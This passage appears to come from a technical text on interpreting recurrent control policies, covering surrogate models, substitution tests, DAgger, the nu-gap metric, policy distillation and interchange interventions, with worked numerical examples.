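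Automata are inefficient for quantities that vary continuously. The cart's order-one controller changes its running average by 0.1 (o − z) at each step. If an automaton rounds the average to the nearest 0.1, it needs 41 states to cover the range from −2 to 2, and observations within 0.5 of the stored value have no effect because the change rounds to zero. Reducing this dead zone to 0.05 takes 401 states. Random rounding would preserve the change on average but add noise to the actions. The linear model needs one state variable and has no dead zone. Automata are also inefficient for counting. The ideal predictor of coin tosses needs 231 discrete states for episodes of up to 20 tosses, but two linear state variables can hold the counts for episodes of any length.

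A weighted automaton lies between the two because it takes symbols as input but has continuous memory. It is the natural choice for a controller like the one that adds 1 to its memory after s and halves it after r.

The number of extracted states can indicate which kind of memory a policy has. If the policy remembers only a few distinct facts, the number should level off as the recording gets longer. In randomised Atari games, Danesh's group found that different episodes shared some states but mostly produced new ones. They suggest that either the quantisation was inadequate or the policies had stored many separate action sequences and followed whichever best matched the current observations.

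## Substitution and intervention: running the surrogate and perturbing the network

A surrogate that predicts a controller's recorded actions well can still fail to control the plant. Substitution tests for this by letting the surrogate drive the plant in the network's place. A surrogate that passes may still differ internally from the network. An analyst can test for this by intervening on the memory of both in the same way and comparing their later actions.

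### A good fit and a diverging plant

Take a plant that is unstable without control:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Suppose a controller with the rule u = −0.25x multiplies the plant's state by 0.95 at every step, so the state shrinks towards zero. A surrogate with the rule u = −0.19x always has an error of 24% of the true action. On data with mean zero, its fit percentage is therefore 76%, and it leaves only 6% of the variance unexplained. But when the surrogate controls the plant, the state grows by 1% per step and doubles about every 70 steps.

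The fit percentage does not depend on the direction of the error. A surrogate with u = −0.31 x also has a fit of 76%, but it stabilises the plant with a factor of 0.89. Even u = −0.40 x stabilises the plant, although its fit is only 40%. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises this plant, and the original controller is close to the lower limit. For a more complicated plant, the analyst may not know these limits and has to run the surrogate long enough to see slow divergence. In this example, the state is only 22% larger after 20 steps under u = −0.19 x.

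An unsuitable test signal can produce this error. Suppose the network applies −0.25 x while x lies between −1 and 1, and clips inputs outside that range. If the analyst feeds it Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.85, the input falls within the range 76% of the time. The best linear gain is then 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19, whereas the network's gain in normal operation near zero is 0.25.

A surrogate with memory also has to start from the right state. When the cart's position and running average are both 1, the order-one controller's action is −0.01, but a surrogate that takes over at that moment with an empty memory outputs −0.06. The analyst can avoid this error by running the surrogate alongside the network before the handover, or by starting it when the episode starts.

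### Compounding errors and DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how such errors accumulate. If a learner disagrees with an expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each of T steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake can lead to situations missing from the recordings, where the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that didn't compound would add at most 0.1.

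The bound is tighter if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert recovers within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is.

The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects data in those situations:

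1. Record the expert and fit a policy to its actions.
2. Let the fitted policy control the plant, and ask the expert what it would have done at each step.
3. Add the answers to the earlier data, refit the policy to everything, and repeat from step 2.

At the end, the analyst keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In the clipping example, the surrogate with gain 0.19 would drive the plant through small values of x, where the network outputs −0.25x. If the old and new recordings have the same sum of squared observations, refitting to both gives a gain of 0.22, which makes the state shrink by 2% per step.

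According to the main theorem, a number of rounds roughly proportional to T is enough to find a good policy. In the situations that this policy itself leads to, its error is at most a term of order 1/T above the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on all the collected data. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss. The analyst still has to choose the type of model, and DAgger can't produce a third-order linear model that imitates the network on those data if none exists.

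Fox and Boots point out that DAgger also works for policies whose state comes from system identification. When the expert is a recurrent network, it has to run alongside the surrogate and receive the same observations, so that its hidden state reflects the current episode. Generating thousands of extra actions from the network takes little compute, but those actions may be poor if the surrogate has driven the plant far outside the network's training conditions.

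The need for such data depends on the task. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to deep policies. On a task where small errors quickly lead to failure, the surrogate nearly matched the expert and improved with more expert trajectories. On another, where a vehicle has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, small errors mattered little and plain imitation was enough.

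### A distance for systems under feedback

Control theory has a measure of whether two systems behave alike in a loop. *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (2008) traces this gap metric to Zames and El-Sakkary, and a later version, the ν-gap, to Vinnicombe. For two controllers C₁ and C₂ with one input and one output, the separation at each frequency is

|C₁ − C₂| / ( √(1 + |C₁|²) √(1 + |C₂|²) )

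The ν-gap between two controllers is their largest separation at any frequency (*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, 2026). If the controllers fail a further condition on the number of encirclements in the complex plane, the ν-gap is 1 by definition.

The loop has a matching stability margin, which also lies between 0 and 1. With the controller written as u = −C x and the plant as P, it is the smallest value over all frequencies of

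|1 + PC| / ( √(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²) )

A surrogate is certain to keep the loop stable if its distance from the original controller is below this margin. For the unstable plant with C = 0.25, the margin is 0.048. The surrogate with gain 0.19 is at a distance of 0.057, so it has no guarantee, and the plant does diverge. A gain of 0.20 is exactly at the margin, and the state neither grows nor shrinks. A gain of 0.31, at a distance of 0.056, also has no guarantee but stabilises the plant, so exceeding the margin doesn't prove that a surrogate will destabilise the loop.

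The ν-gap can still rank surrogates better than a fit on white noise. For the cart's order-one controller, the surrogate without memory had a fit of 81% and failed, while the one that halved every action had a fit of 50% and worked. The ν-gap ranks them correctly, with distances from the original of 0.050 and 0.031, because it depends on the frequency where the controllers differ most, and the missing memory matters most for slow motion. Neither surrogate is guaranteed to work, since both distances exceed the margin of the cart's loop, which is at most 0.01.

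Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006), in *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees*, show that a smaller distance between two plants guarantees a larger remaining margin and a smaller difference in closed-loop performance. A surrogate changes the controller rather than the plant, but the plant may also differ from the simulator. *Stabilization of Cascaded Two-Port Networked Systems with Simultaneous Nonlinear Uncertainties* (2020) recounts a result by Qiu and Davison for simultaneous changes in the plant and controller. Both errors reduce the same margin. In the example, the original controller works as long as the plant's growth factor is below 1.25, but the limit falls to 1.22 with the surrogate of gain 0.22.

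The distance and the margin depend on the units. If the analyst measures u in units a tenth as large, the gains become 2.5 and 1.9, their distance rises to 0.104 and the margin rises to 0.083. A distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with the margin of the same loop in the same units. The *Descriptor System Tools (DSTOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) reports another common criticism, that many very different systems lie at the maximum distance of 1. For a nonlinear network, these formulas apply only to a linear approximation near one operating point.

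### Replacing trained policies

*SINDy-RL* tested substitution on feedforward policies. In a task that involved swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, it replaced a network with 4,674 parameters with a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients. Over 15 slightly different starting conditions, the median return of the two differed by about 1%. The training data came from letting the network control a learned model of the plant, adding noise to the resulting states and recording the network's action at each noisy state. The fitting procedure encouraged coefficients of zero, but the final polynomials weren't sparse, so they are still long.

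Replacing the simulated swimmer's network with a polynomial also changed median performance only slightly. On the cylinder in a flowing fluid, the polynomial couldn't reproduce the network's nearly on-off control and achieved less than half of its drag reduction. Most of the training data came from inside the cycle that the network normally follows. Under the polynomial's control, the flow reached states where the 20 polynomials in the fitted ensemble gave differing outputs, and it had difficulty returning to the cycle. An error in the shape of the policy thus led to states that the training data covered poorly, as in the analysis by Ross and colleagues.

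A surrogate can also outperform the network. After too much training, the pole-balancing network became unstable near the upright position. The polynomial fitted to this network balanced the pole, and its median return was about 20% higher than the network's. However, an engineer couldn't use the polynomial to find out why the network fails.

A surrogate can also succeed at a task while behaving differently from the network it replaces. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree replaced a network that balances a pole and succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps. The network applied smooth forces, while the tree switched rapidly between opposite ones and kept the pole swinging between two limits, which could cause more wear on a real machine. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026)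 reports a loss in task performance. In a simulation built on data from a Belgian offshore wind farm, the distilled policy reduced the cost of deviating from scheduled power by 82%, compared with 93% for the original policy.

Researchers have run the same test on some recurrent policies. The automata that Koul and colleagues extracted kept the full score in Pong but lost about half of it in Breakout. Fan and Obst's student with linear memory defended the goal as well as its teacher. A literature search found no study that identified a state-space model from a recurrent policy's recordings and then used it to control the plant in the policy's place, though the search may have missed one.

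### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies a value held in memory from one episode into another. The analyst records the network in a source episode and a target episode, and runs the surrogate on the same observations. At a chosen step of the target episode, the analyst replaces one of the surrogate's variables and the corresponding part of the network's hidden state with their values from the source. The network and the surrogate then continue with the target's observations, and the analyst compares their later actions.

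The corresponding part may be a direction spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that finds such directions by gradient descent, called distributed alignment search. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to GRUs and LSTMs trained on number tasks. With the symbols adapted, the new hidden state is

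h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (I − S) Q h_target + S Q h_source ]

where Q is a rotation and S is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to exchange and zeros elsewhere. For an LSTM, h has to include the cell state.

Suppose a network holds two copies of the cart's running average, each with a weight of 0.025 in the action, while the surrogate holds one copy with a weight of 0.05. The average is 1 in the target episode and 2 in the source. Replacing the target value with the source value in the surrogate raises its next three actions by 0.05, 0.045 and 0.0405. Replacing only one of the network's copies has half that effect, which reveals a redundancy that the surrogate leaves out. Rotating the two copies' coordinates by 45 degrees gives a single coordinate proportional to their sum, and replacing that coordinate reproduces the surrogate's prediction.

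For networks with discrete outputs, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials in which the network gives the output that the altered algorithm predicts. For continuous actions, comparing the predicted and actual changes caused by the intervention is better than comparing the actions themselves. If the actions have a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted change is 0.05, a network that doesn't react to the intervention still has a fit of 95% on the actions.

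The size of the change matters too. The tanh unit that stores one bit, z(t) = tanh(1.5 z(t−1)), rests at 0.859. It returns there if the analyst lowers it by 0.5, but if the analyst lowers it by 1, it moves to −0.859 and stays there. A linear surrogate would predict that the larger change has twice the effect and decays at the same rate, so it could match the network for small changes and fail for large ones.

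Success on new episodes, at different times and with changes of different sizes, is evidence that the surrogate's variable and update rule correspond to something in the network over the tested range. Failure is harder to interpret because the surrogate may have the wrong mechanism, the search may have missed the right direction, or the exchange may have produced a hidden state that never occurs in operation.

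### How a wrong surrogate can pass

The analyst chooses or fits the correspondence between surrogate and network, and a flexible enough choice makes the test uninformative. Suppose a surrogate matches the network's actions in every episode. For each surrogate state, the analyst could list a hidden state recorded when the surrogate was in that state. To imitate a change in the surrogate's state, the analyst inserts the listed hidden state into the network. The network then continues as it would have after the history that led to that hidden state, and the surrogate already predicts those actions. Every behaviourally perfect surrogate therefore passes the test, whatever the network's internal structure.

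Restricting the map to linear functions rules out such lists but leaves the surrogate's coordinates free. In the grey-box example, raising the PID controller's stored last error by 1 lowered only the next action, by 3, in the first form. In the incremental form, which also remembers its last action, the same change lowered the next action by 8 and every later one by 5. If the analyst also raises that remembered action by 5, the incremental form responds exactly like the first. A linear map can combine the two changes, so the first form passes as a surrogate for a network that uses the incremental one. To distinguish the two forms, the analyst must decide before the test which units are supposed to hold the last error.

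*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines more generally whether mechanistic explanations of this kind are unique. A pass is more informative if the analyst fits the map on some pairs of episodes and tests it on others, gives rival surrogates equally flexible maps, and repeats the procedure on an untrained network.

Linear maps can pass or fail the intervention test, as two results from networks that aren't controllers show. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports 100% accuracy for a small feedforward network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the carry digit in arithmetic problems, fitting the rotation on 1,024 pairs of problems and testing it on 64 others. The exchange produced the predicted answer in 1.6%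 of the test pairs for one version and 12.5% for the other. Accuracy was also low on the pairs used to select the rotation (3.1% and 9.4%), so the search had not found a good correspondence. The study tried four layers and two positions in the text, so the models may still represent the carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

### Interventions on recurrent controllers

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed interventions on a recurrent policy. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network has three recurrent layers, and each position in a layer's memory corresponds to a square of the board. Linear classifiers applied to these positions could predict the direction from which the agent would next enter a square and the direction in which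 it would next push a box off it.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers chose 400 levels with a short and a long solution. The solutions differed in the agent's route in half of the levels and in a box's route in the other half. The researchers added the classifier's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and a direction vector to that of a square at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for random vectors of similar length.

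| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route, but the learned vectors were far more effective on average. The plan in the memory therefore influences what the agent does. The experiment doesn't test an update rule, because Bush and colleagues had no surrogate to predict how the memory would change after the intervention.

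Information that a classifier can decode doesn't always strongly affect the network's actions. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a classifier for the agent's own direction had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72.3 out of 100. Yet interventions with it changed the action as intended in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best. Only interventions with the classifier for box directions had a strong effect. The difference from the first row of the table may be partly due to the method, since Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" vectors at every step and judged the whole solution.

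Li and colleagues found that implanting only the hidden-state directions most closely related to the route was enough for agents using their GRU maze policy to settle on a good route quickly. When they randomised only those directions and preserved the rest, the advantage disappeared. They also constructed random hidden states that produced the same actions as the trained policy. These still aligned with behaviour in about three dimensions, whereas the trained policy's states kept correlations above 0.7 in all ten dimensions tested. Part of any alignment between hidden states and behaviour can therefore arise because the readout has to produce the right actions.

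Mikulik and colleagues came closer to an interchange with a surrogate. They used a flexible neural network to translate an ideal agent's memory into a recurrent network's hidden state, then compared the outputs. The ideal agent served as the surrogate and was the known solution of a prediction or gambling task. The literature search found no interchange intervention between a recurrent controller and a state-space model fitted to it. Such an experiment would be easy to check on Ger and Barak's cart, because the direction to change and the correct response can be calculated algebraically for a linear network of rank one.
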